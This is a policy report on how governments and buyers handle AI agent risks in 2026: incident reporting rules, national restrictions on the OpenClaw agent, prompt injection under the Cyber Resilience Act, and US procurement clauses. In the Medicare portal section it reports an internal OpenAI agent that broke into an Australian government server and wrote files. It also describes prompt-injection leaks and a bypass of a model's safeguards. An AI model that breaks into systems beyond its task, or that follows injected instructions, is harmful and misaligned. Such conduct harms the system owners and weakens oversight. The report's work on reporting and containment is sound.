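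Reporting the attack as a severe incident would avoid the problem, since the final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not a remedy exists. The guide at cyberresilienceact.eu describes a severe incident as one that affects a product's ability to protect data or functions, which would include the leak of the contract. But the act's preamble describes a narrower case, in which an attack on the maker's own development, production or maintenance puts users at risk, so the company can't be sure that the attack qualifies.

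The Commission does not explain on its page what happens if no measure ever becomes available. Sorena notes that Article 16 deals with flaws that have no measure "yet", but the article requires secure handling of the report. The public record is affected too, because ENISA adds a publicly known vulnerability to the European database only after a measure is available, and in agreement with the maker. If a maker could insist that nothing it offers counts as a measure, buyers might never find the attack in the database.

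### Voluntary reporting in the United States

The laws in the table mostly require reports from the victim of an incident or the maker of the flawed product. When a developer's agent breaks into another company, the developer may be neither. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 address this case directly, but they are voluntary.

The last three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), notifying government (practice 9) and sharing information publicly (practice 10). Another practice is for developers to create channels in advance for outsiders to report control incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA add that some practices may apply only above a certain severity.

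These practices and Article 14 cover largely different cases. A prompt injection attack can trigger the European reporting duty but is not in itself a control incident. An agent that misbehaves without an attacker is a control incident but usually not an exploited vulnerability. A multinational developer whose procedures follow only one of the two documents would miss cases covered by the other.

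The agencies do not appear to have replied to Parnes's criticism that the practices leave victims exposed. The document lists affected parties ahead of government and the public among those to tell, but victims cannot enforce a voluntary practice, and they may not know they are victims until the developer contacts them. The British bill would protect some victims better by requiring data centres and managed IT providers to notify customers whom an incident is likely to harm. But a duty to notify customers would not cover a company that a rogue agent broke into, because that company has no contract with the agent's developer.

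A developer that wants to report an incident to the government also has to use forms designed for attacks. CISA introduced a more detailed incident form on 9 November. According to Mascellino, it includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and describes activity using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of adversary behaviour. Those terms can describe an agent guessing a password, but they do not explain why it did so, and no adversary is directing the agent. CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure, which may encourage companies to be frank but does not help victims find out about an incident.

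The agencies know that parts of this system are missing. NIST's report on the May workshop lists information sharing among the areas for future work.

### The Medicare portal

An Australian case from the same year shows how reporting can go wrong when no deadline applies. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page.

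Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
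| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | By this date, the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials know |

The damage was limited. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither side found evidence that it had seen personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's email to Services Australia partly supports this, since it mentions that the agent created a small test file and read it back.

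The government objected mainly to the delay. Albanese said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). For almost eight of the 12 weeks between the breach and the email, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out only through a retrospective review of what it called "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and then knew for at least another four weeks without telling the victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A staged system such as the EU's, with a short warning first and the details later, is meant to prevent this kind of delay.

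OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It emailed about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where outsiders send tips about flaws they have noticed. That inbox is reasonable for someone who has only noticed a flaw, but OpenAI had to tell the agency that someone had already exploited one, which is far more urgent. It could have contacted the Australian Signals Directorate as well. Services Australia then caused further delay by taking five days to confirm the flaw and alert the directorate, and Bot Mutiny reports that it did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

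### Which duties applied

No law appears to have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government by a particular date. Australia's critical infrastructure law sets reporting deadlines of 12 and 72 hours, but only for those responsible for the affected asset. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report certain breaches of personal information that it holds. That would have been Services Australia, and nobody found evidence that the agent had reached personal information. A 2024 law requires businesses to report ransom payments, but there was no ransom. Services Australia did have to report the incident to the directorate under the government's security policy.

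Foreign rules do not seem to have required OpenAI to report the incident. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect the day after OpenAI's email, and it would not have applied anyway because the flaw was in a government website and the agent was an internal system that OpenAI was not selling. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury, and the provision on models that deceive their developers doesn't seem to fit this case either. The US practices, which would have advised OpenAI to contact Services Australia, did not come out until October.

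If the agent had exploited a flaw in an ordinary server product sold in the EU after 11 September, the product's maker would have had to decide whether a "malicious actor" was involved. OpenAI had not told its agent to break in, and it is unclear whether an agent can be malicious. The maker could therefore argue that it did not have to report the flaw, even though criminals could use it too. The severe incident category might still apply, because the definition of an incident does not depend on intent.

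Australia responded with a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. Information Age reports that the breach has also strengthened the Labor government's case for introducing dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. To cover another breach like the Medicare one, the legislation would have to place a duty on the developer or operator of the agent that caused it, regardless of who owns the system the agent entered.

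A reporting deadline would help less than the public argument about delay suggests. If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour duty from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But the deadline would not have shortened the almost eight weeks in which the agent went unnoticed, because under nearly all of these laws the reporting period starts only when someone becomes aware of the problem. A developer that rarely checks its logs can comply with even the shortest deadline, so a reporting duty for agents also needs a duty to monitor them.

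## Restrictions on where agents may be used

Governments and employers can decide where people may use agents before anything goes wrong, whereas reporting duties apply only afterwards. An agency may advise against a use and leave the decision to the organisation. An authority or employer may allow the use on conditions, such as prior approval or a separate network, or ban it outright. News reports often call all three measures bans. In 2026, agencies issued a lot of advice on agents, but outright bans were rare, and the known ones mostly covered an institution's own staff and devices.

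### The advice to keep to low-risk tasks

The Five Eyes agencies' guidance of May 2026 gives the strongest advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether the task needs an agent, because dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

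In the NCSC-UK post, David C sets a more flexible test, which is whether the system can tolerate the risk that remains after all safeguards. A procurement agent that can pay only verified suppliers, up to £2,000 a day, passes this test if its owner can afford to lose that money. It arguably fails the Five Eyes test, though, because contracts and payments are sensitive however low the limit is.

The Five Eyes advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The agencies report in the same introduction that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". The agents in their examples approve payments, handle refunds and install software on every company device. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents only did low-stakes work. They most likely mean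 low-risk tasks as a starting point, since they conclude by advising organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" such tasks.

### What "low-risk" means for an agent that reads email

The agencies do not define "low-risk". The closest they come is to recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is more useful than classifying its tasks, because a harmless task can require dangerous access. For example, sorting a manager's email is routine work, but the mailbox may contain contracts, medical letters and password-reset links, and anyone can add text to it by sending an email.

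The table applies the agencies' two conditions to three imaginary email agents.

| Agent | Worst result of a malicious email | Low-risk? | Non-sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves messages from a public enquiries inbox into folders | An urgent message goes to the wrong folder | Usually | Only if people don't send personal details |
| Summarises one manager's mailbox as plain text | The manager acts on a false summary | Depends on the decision | No |
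| Reads the mailbox, opens links and sends replies | Confidential messages leak, or an attacker takes over other accounts | No | No |

Only the first could meet both conditions, and it is much less useful than the assistants that companies want to sell. If applied strictly, the Five Eyes advice would therefore exclude most email assistants, though the agencies do not say so. They use an email-monitoring agent to illustrate prompt injection, but do not advise against deploying one.

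An agent can also become riskier without anyone intending it. If the operator of the enquiries inbox lets the agent send acknowledgements, an attacker who hijacks the agent has a way to send data out. The agencies want designers to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks cannot take on riskier ones by themselves. The operator needs a similar rule for its own staff, requiring a new assessment whenever they add a tool.

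Organisations do not closely follow the advice. The agencies' remark about critical infrastructure and defence suggests that organisations with a great deal to lose already use agents. Staff can also start using AI tools before they have official permission, even when the tools are ordinary chatbots. Both chambers of the US Congress have approved a short list of chatbots, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Representative Anna Paulina Luna as saying that many staff also use Grok, which is not on the list. The newspaper describes Congress as adopting the technology "quickly, broadly and with little oversight".

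### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an agent that users direct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, launched in November 2025 and spread quickly in China. It can clear a user's inbox or check them in for a flight. These tasks require access to a lot of private data.

On 10 March 2026 CNCERT, the national emergency response team, warned that poor installation and use of the agent had already caused serious security problems. CGTN (2026) reports that CNCERT named prompt injection as a key threat because hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent leak data.

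A day later a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry, MIIT, published guidelines known as the "six dos and six don'ts", according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), sets different conditions for four settings:

| Setting | Main risks | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Malicious plug-ins; spread through the internal network | Separate network segment; no unapproved agents on internal networks |
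| Software development and maintenance | Hijacked devices; exposed passwords | Virtual machine or sandbox; no administrator rights; human approval of important operations |
| Personal assistant | Stolen personal data; prompt injection | Access to necessary folders only; extra confirmation of dangerous commands |
| Financial trading | Mistaken trades; account takeover | Network isolation; human review; an emergency cut-off |

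The document calls itself a set of recommendations, although some of the wording sounds like a ban. One recommendation is to keep the agent from reading untrusted documents. If users could follow this completely, indirect prompt injection would no longer be a problem, but an office agent that cannot read anything from outside the office has few uses.

A separate warning to industrial companies about production lines, which Huanqiu also carried, says that OpenClaw has inherent defects in its permission controls and more than 80 disclosed vulnerabilities. It warns that the agent could ignore an operator's legitimate commands and issue wrong ones that stop production or damage equipment. It does not prohibit companies from using the agent, but refers them to existing industrial security rules and the "six dos and six don'ts", and lists further measures. The first is that, in principle, companies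 should not grant OpenClaw system-level privileges.

The reported bans are in private notices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources, reports that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, were warned against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees were banned from installing it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said that a ban also covered the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval, and several required staff to report existing installations so that their superiors could check and possibly remove them.

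*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and the ministry did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. Later accounts were less careful. Tom's Hardware's headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, reduced a mixture of warnings, approvals and bans to a single ban. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, then repeated the claim of a ban in *Warning for OpenClaw Users*, but added the word "reportedly".

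If Bloomberg's sources are right, the notices bind the employees who received them, as any employer's rules would, but do not stop private companies from using the agent. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published further guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Their advice on safe installation would make little sense if the government had banned the agent nationwide.

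### Restrictions in other countries

The Dutch data protection authority warned of major security risks from agents such as OpenClaw on 12 February, a month before the Chinese notices. It urged people and organisations to keep such agents off systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. The authority chose to give advice, although EU data protection law also allows it to order an organisation to stop processing personal data.

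In South Korea, the best-known restrictions came from employers. In February, the technology companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot restricted the use of OpenClaw on their networks and work devices. These rules bind only the companies' own staff.

Singapore advised people on how to use OpenClaw. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, applies the country's framework for agents to OpenClaw. Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) directed readers to that study and described the benefits of such agents as real and the risks as serious. Thailand gave similar advice, recommending that users run the agent in an isolated environment and keep its management interface off the public internet.

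Some public bodies have excluded agents by approving only simpler tools. In March 2026 the office that manages the US Senate's computers cleared three chatbots for use with Senate data, in a memo reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the memo approving Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for use*. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that six months later Senate offices were still not authorised to use more advanced tools. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) quotes a Senate rule that platforms "cannot independently access" internal drives, email and other Senate resources, and reports that some of the excluded tools are still being evaluated. Because the rule restricts access, it might in principle allow an agent that cannot reach these resources independently.

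In February 2026, the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features, such as writing and summarising assistants, on its members' and staff's work devices. Its technical staff could not guarantee the security of data that these features sent to outside cloud services. Most of the features were not agents, and the decision was not about hidden instructions.

| Issuer | Scope | Stated reason | Force |
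|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch data protection authority | OpenClaw and similar agents on systems with sensitive data | Data leaks and account takeover | Advice |
| Naver, Kakao and Karrot | OpenClaw on work devices and company networks | Protection of company information | Employer's rule |
| European Parliament | Built-in AI features on work devices | Data sent to outside services | Institution's rule |
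| MIIT's vulnerability database | OpenClaw in offices, development, homes and finance | Plug-ins, leaks, hijacking, prompt injection | Advice |
| Chinese state bodies and banks (reported) | OpenClaw on office devices and some phones | Security | Employer's rule; some bans, some prior approval |
| US Senate | Tools that can reach Senate drives and email by themselves | Risk to sensitive systems, according to Chen | Institution's rule |
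| Singapore's CSA and IMDA | OpenClaw | Serious cybersecurity risks | Advice |

The issuers in the table say they are concerned about what the software can access and where the data might go. None is known to have justified its restriction by saying that prompt injection can never be fixed.

The US government has imposed broader and more forceful restrictions on AI for reasons that are not specific to agents. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security barred civilian agencies from buying or using products from the Chinese company DeepSeek because sensitive data could reach Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*). That concern applies to a DeepSeek chatbot as much as to an agent.

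In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass allowed the model to find and potentially exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models for everyone. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the ban ended within weeks. Fable 5 became widely available again, while access to the more powerful Mythos 5 was limited to government-approved US organisations. The concern was misuse by attackers, but the result is relevant to agents because the government replaced a ban with a limit on who could use the more dangerous model.

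### Known exploitable vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has binding rules that could keep an agent off the market. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require digital products to be sold "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". National authorities will be able to order a maker to fix, withdraw or recall a product that does not comply. If prompt injection counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, the act could prohibit the sale of almost every agent that reads outside text.

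The act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". It does not define "known".

The argument that prompt injection qualifies is straightforward. Every maker of agents knows about it, and developers publish the rates at which attacks succeed. Attacks are possible under practical conditions, since an ordinary email could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. The definition does not require that a fix exist. A rule that excused unfixable flaws would oddly require a maker to repair a small bug before selling its product but allow it to leave a worse one in place because nobody knew how to repair it.

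The opposing argument relies on the wording that introduces the requirement. Makers must meet it "on the basis of" their cybersecurity risk assessment and "where applicable", and the act's general standard is a level of security appropriate to the risks. On this reading, the maker must consider how customers will use the whole product. If ordinary software stops a hijacked model from doing anything harmful, an attacker cannot effectively use the flaw, so it is not exploitable in that product.

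The act also explains how products that are high-risk AI systems can comply with both it and the AI Act. Lawmakers therefore expected at least some AI products to comply, although they may have had simpler systems in mind than language model agents.

A maker that considers a requirement inapplicable has to justify this in its technical documentation, so the words "where applicable" do not give makers a general exemption. The maker of an assistant that can read a whole mailbox and send messages anywhere would struggle to explain why email attacks are irrelevant to the assistant.

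Under the most workable reading, the vulnerability is the route by which an injected instruction can cause harm, as in the earlier example of the French email assistant. If an injected instruction can make that assistant upload a contract to any website, and the maker knows this, the assistant has a known exploitable vulnerability. If the maker restricts uploads to addresses the customer has approved, that route is largely closed, and the assistant could probably be sold even though its model still follows injected instructions. The act would then restrict the assistant's default access but not ban it.

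This reading leaves some hard cases. The restricted assistant can still give its owner a false summary, and whether that counts as effective use by an adversary probably depends on what the owner relies on it for. Customers buy a general-purpose agent because it can go anywhere and use any tool, so it may have too many harmful routes for its maker to close. Authorities and courts can't settle these questions through enforcement until the requirement applies, so makers designing products for 2028 have to guess.

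Under the act, products already on the market by December 2027 have to meet the requirement only if their makers substantially modify them later. Adding a payment tool to an old email assistant might well count as a substantial modification, because it gives the product a new purpose. The act mostly excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so it may not cover OpenClaw itself. But a company that sells a packaged version in the EU would be responsible for that product.

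### What the AI Act restricts

The AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as some forms of social scoring, but it does not ban agents as such. Its cybersecurity duties depend on what a system is used for. Software that scores job applicants is normally high-risk, so the duties would apply to the recruiter's system that can be misled by a hidden sentence in a CV. They usually would not apply to an ordinary email assistant or procurement agent, even though an attacker could do more damage with it. The Act's risk categories mainly reflect threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not always match the damage a hijacked agent can do.

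Makers of high-risk systems must take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail. They must also reduce risks until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". This is close to David C's test, but the act makes it a legal duty. The maker first judges whether the risk is acceptable, and an authority can later disagree. Organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities if they have reason to believe that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights.

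Under the 2026 amendments, these duties apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, so a company that uses a language model to sort CVs in December 2026 does not yet have to meet them. The duties apply to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2028. The amendments left AI in machinery to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This duty mainly concerns threats such as theft of the model, so it is unclear how far it requires resistance to prompt injection. These developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which could include an attack that works against thousands of organisations using the same model.

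Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Where necessary and appropriate, it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power suits a dangerous model better than a badly designed agent, because withdrawing a model would disable every product built on it, including CV scorers with no tools and customer service agents with a few fixed actions. If the fault lies in one company's email assistant, a national authority can target that product more precisely.

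### From "unfixable" to "restricted"

Someone who argues that governments should restrict agents because prompt injection cannot be fixed must also show that a successful attack would do more harm than the people affected can tolerate, and that lesser safeguards would not reduce that harm enough.

Suppose an agent saves a company £3,000 a month, and a flaw in its model gives attackers a 1% chance of success each month, whatever the agent can access. If the agent can read every mailbox and a leak would cost £1 million, the expected loss is £10,000 a month, and the company should not use it. If the agent can read only one inbox and the worst leak would cost £20,000, the expected loss is £200 a month, so the agent is worth using.

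Nobody knows whether the chance of a successful attack is 1% or 10%, because it depends on what attackers do. The worst possible loss is often easier to establish, since it depends on what the agent can access. That favours restricting access over setting an acceptable rate of successful attacks. The average loss can also be the wrong measure for some organisations. A hospital may refuse a small chance of losing its patient records even if the expected savings are larger than the expected loss.

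The people harmed by an agent may also have had no say in whether it was used. A company can accept a risk to its own money, but it has less right to accept one on behalf of customers whose messages it stores. This is the best reason for a government to impose limits rather than let each operator decide how much risk to accept. It applies most strongly to public services, because people often can't choose another provider.

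An operator has the same reason to keep an agent away from patient records today whether a fix will arrive next year or never, so the flaw's permanence adds less to the argument for limits than it might seem. It does change how long the limits have to last. If a reliable fix were due in six months, a company could wait for it, but if none may ever come, the company needs limits that its staff can work with for years.

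Defenders of agents can argue that an agent should be compared with the clerk who would otherwise do the job. Criminals regularly persuade employees to change a supplier's bank details, and nobody proposes to ban employees from reading email. The comparison is a fair objection to any rule that demands perfect resistance to manipulation. But the same wording may work against every copy of an agent, while clerks differ in what fools them. An agent can also take many more actions than a clerk before anyone notices.

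Governments have reason to avoid bans because they want people to use agents. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of new intelligent devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. While some state bodies were restricting OpenClaw, local agencies in cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies building on it, according to The Star. The White House told US federal agencies in April 2025 to remove barriers to adopting AI, and the British government has been working with Anthropic on an agent to help jobseekers. These plans are compatible with limiting what agents can access, but not with a general ban.

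Bans may also lead employees who find an agent helpful to install it on a personal phone, where their employer has no logs and no control over what it can reach. The reported Chinese rules on personal phones may have been an attempt to prevent this. An organisation could be safer if it approved an agent with narrow access than if it imposed a ban that many people ignored.

A ban is easier to justify when an agent's access cannot be narrowed without defeating its purpose, or when the organisation cannot check that anyone has narrowed it. OpenClaw is a plausible example. Users value its access to their files, messages and accounts, and each user can install and configure it differently. A bank with thousands of office computers may reasonably decide that it cannot inspect every installation. But this argument applies to one product in one kind of workplace, and the bank could still approve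 a customer service agent with a dozen fixed actions.

The Five Eyes agencies expect organisations to loosen restrictions in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more autonomy and when to reduce it. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

It is hard to know when restrictions on an agent can safely be relaxed. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. If the model's weakness is permanent, better evaluation may confirm that it is still there. An operator can get firmer evidence by testing the external controls that limit what the model can do. An organisation could therefore safely give an agent more autonomy over actions that software checks one by one, while still preventing it from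 both reading strangers' messages and sending confidential data in the same session.

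## Procurement rules and outside audits

A buyer usually cannot inspect the controls inside an agent, but it can require the seller to promise them in a contract. If the contract includes a recommendation from voluntary guidance, a seller that ignores it is in breach. Governments can do this without passing a law, and they buy enough software to influence what companies offer other customers. An independent audit can test a seller's claims.

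### What a contract can ask about an unfixable flaw

Agency guidance needs rewriting before it can serve as a contract term. The Five Eyes agencies recommend short-lived credentials, for example, but a buyer and a seller could disagree about what "short-lived" means. A contract can require each credential to expire when the task ends or after an hour, whichever comes first, and anyone with access to the system can check whether it does.

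Buyers also have to avoid requiring promises that sellers can't keep. A promise that the product has no known vulnerabilities would raise the same problem as the similar requirement in the Cyber Resilience Act. A careful seller of an agent that reads outside email might refuse to sign and lose the sale to a careless seller who signs anyway. A promise about what the product will not do is safer for both sides. For example, the seller of a procurement agent can truthfully promise that the product will not pay an account that staff have not verified, whatever the model outputs.

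The table lists terms that remain useful even if nobody ever fixes the model, with the closest US federal rule for each.

| Subject | Possible contract term | Closest US federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | A full list of tools, data sources and outside addresses, with notice before any addition | M-25-22 suggests notice of new features |
| Test results | Attack success rates by scenario, with the number of attempts and whether the attacker adapted | M-25-22 requires terms that allow independent evaluation |
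| Logs | A copy of every tool call and of the text the model read, kept for a fixed period | The GSA's March 2026 draft clause counted logs as government data |
| Approval points | A list of actions that software blocks until a named person approves them | M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact AI |
| Incidents | A first notice within hours, before the seller knows the cause | The GSA clause sets 72 hours for material violations |
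| Suspension | A switch that the buyer controls | The GSA clause allows suspension at any time |

A right to suspend an agent is of little use if the buyer can't work without it. A department that has moved all its invoices to an agent will hesitate to turn it off during an attack, so the department also needs staff or older software that can take over for a few days.

### The budget office's two memoranda

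The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how federal agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both bind agencies and affect companies only through their contracts with agencies. The White House still listed both among its memoranda in mid-2026.

M-25-21 applies most of its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, access to public services or safety. Agencies must arrange human oversight of these systems and pause or stop using any that don't meet the requirements, according to the National Law Review. They can waive the requirements but must publish the waiver with a justification. An agent that decides benefit claims is clearly high-impact, but one that sorts a department's email probably isn't subject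 to the stricter rules, as is also the case under the EU's AI Act.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets the purchasing rules for contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and for older contracts renewed or extended since then. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance quarterly. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself, and the seller should not have access to that data.

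Keeping test data from the seller is useful when testing for prompt injection, because a seller that has seen the attacks can tune a filter to catch them. But OMB also wants the data to resemble what the system will handle in use, and an ordinary week's email may contain no attacks, so the agency has to add some.

Other terms are only recommendations. OMB encourages agencies to make sellers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one fails. It also tells agencies to consider requiring notice of new features. For an agent, the notice should cover new tools.

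M-25-22 does not mention agents or prompt injection. It also exempts national security systems, the intelligence agencies and common commercial products that merely have AI embedded in them. An email program that can summarise messages would probably be exempt, even though its model reads messages from strangers.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has found that agencies and vendors struggle to reconcile AI guidance with ordinary procurement rules, particularly when deciding when to assess risks. The timing is especially difficult for agents because an agency may assess a product before buying it, then connect it to the finance system six months later.

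### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use. In late September 2026, after two rounds of public comment on drafts, it issued a standard clause for contracts that involve language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking.

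Unlike OMB's memorandum, the clause names agents. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it covers purchases of an "agentic system", a chatbot, or a document tool with a language model as a material feature, if government data goes into or comes out of the model. The email program with the summary button could therefore fall under GSA's clause but not OMB's memorandum. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a seller can't use them to cancel its promises.

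The strongest term for a buyer worried about prompt injection is the right to suspend use of the model "at any time". Will notes that the June draft allowed suspension only until the seller had satisfactorily addressed the performance issues. Because nobody can eliminate prompt injection, the two sides could have argued indefinitely about what "satisfactorily" required. The final wording avoids that argument by letting the government suspend use without a reason and resume it without a fix.

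The government may also run its own automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. These assessments could include attacks by email, but only if an agency thinks to test for them.

The notice terms fit agents less well. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes its outputs worse. This would probably cover an update that doubled the success rate of injected instructions, but it might not cover one that gave the agent access to a second database, since the model's behaviour would be the same. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. But a stranger's email could hijack the agent even if the contractor had complied with the whole contract, and there may then be no violation to report.

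GSA's superseded March draft had a stronger incident term. It would have required a report within 72 hours, daily updates after that, and relevant records to be kept for 90 days, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The draft, published as GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also defined the government's "data outputs" to include logs and the actions a system takes. The final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information". A contractor could argue that this phrase covers the record of an agent's tool calls, which investigators would need most after an attack. An agency that wants those records should ask for them separately.

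Most of the public argument over the clause concerned other matters. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who was relieved that GSA had cut most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which worried about what still counts as "ideological content". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. This is a drawback of strict terms, since a buyer with fewer sellers may end up with a weaker product.

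### Defence contracts, cloud services and attestations

Congress was more specific about attacks in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems. The policy must address threats including adversarial prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering and data leaks. Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the department, and directs the Pentagon to put it into its contracting rules. Suppliers have to meet these requirements only once they appear in their contracts.

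Civilian agencies that buy cloud services rely on FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks a service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Since August 2025 FedRAMP has given priority to conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a service needs features such as single sign-on, access controls and separation of the government's data from other customers'. These features protect against break-ins, but they are not evidence that the model will ignore a hidden instruction in a document that an authorised employee opens.

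The US government has dropped its general requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development practices. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, agencies had to collect a form containing this attestation. On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, rescinded those rules as "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still ask for the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB rescinds the Common Form secure software attestation requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach.

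Losing the old form matters little for agents, because it covered only how programmers wrote and built the software. A company could truthfully sign it and still sell an agent that follows instructions from strangers. The greater risk is that dozens of agencies will now write their own questions about agents, and some will do it badly, while NIST has yet to write its overlays for agents.

| US rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must comply | Agents or prompt injection |
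|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | In force | Agencies | No specific terms |
| M-25-22 | In force | Agencies, and sellers through contracts | Neither |
| GSA clause | Mandatory in covered new contracts since 19 October | Contractors and some subcontractors | Names agentic systems |
| Defence act, section 1512 | Law | Pentagon | Names prompt injection |
| Defence act, section 1513 | Law, but needs contract terms to bind suppliers | Pentagon, then its AI suppliers | Covers AI security in general |
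| FedRAMP priority for AI | In operation | Cloud services that seek authorisation | Covers conversational AI; no injection test |
| M-26-05 | In force | Agencies | Does not mention AI |

### Buyers in other countries

Britain relies mainly on guidance for its own officials. A government procurement note from February 2025 suggests questions that departments can ask bidders about AI, including whether they used it to write the bid. The AI Playbook for government, published the same month, explains prompt injection to civil servants. A department could go further by requiring suppliers to meet the ETSI standard based on Britain's code of practice.

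Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that government buyers can copy into contracts. They cover sellers that use AI to provide a service and sellers that supply an AI system, and include terms on disclosure and record-keeping. These clauses would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI for the agent that entered its portal.

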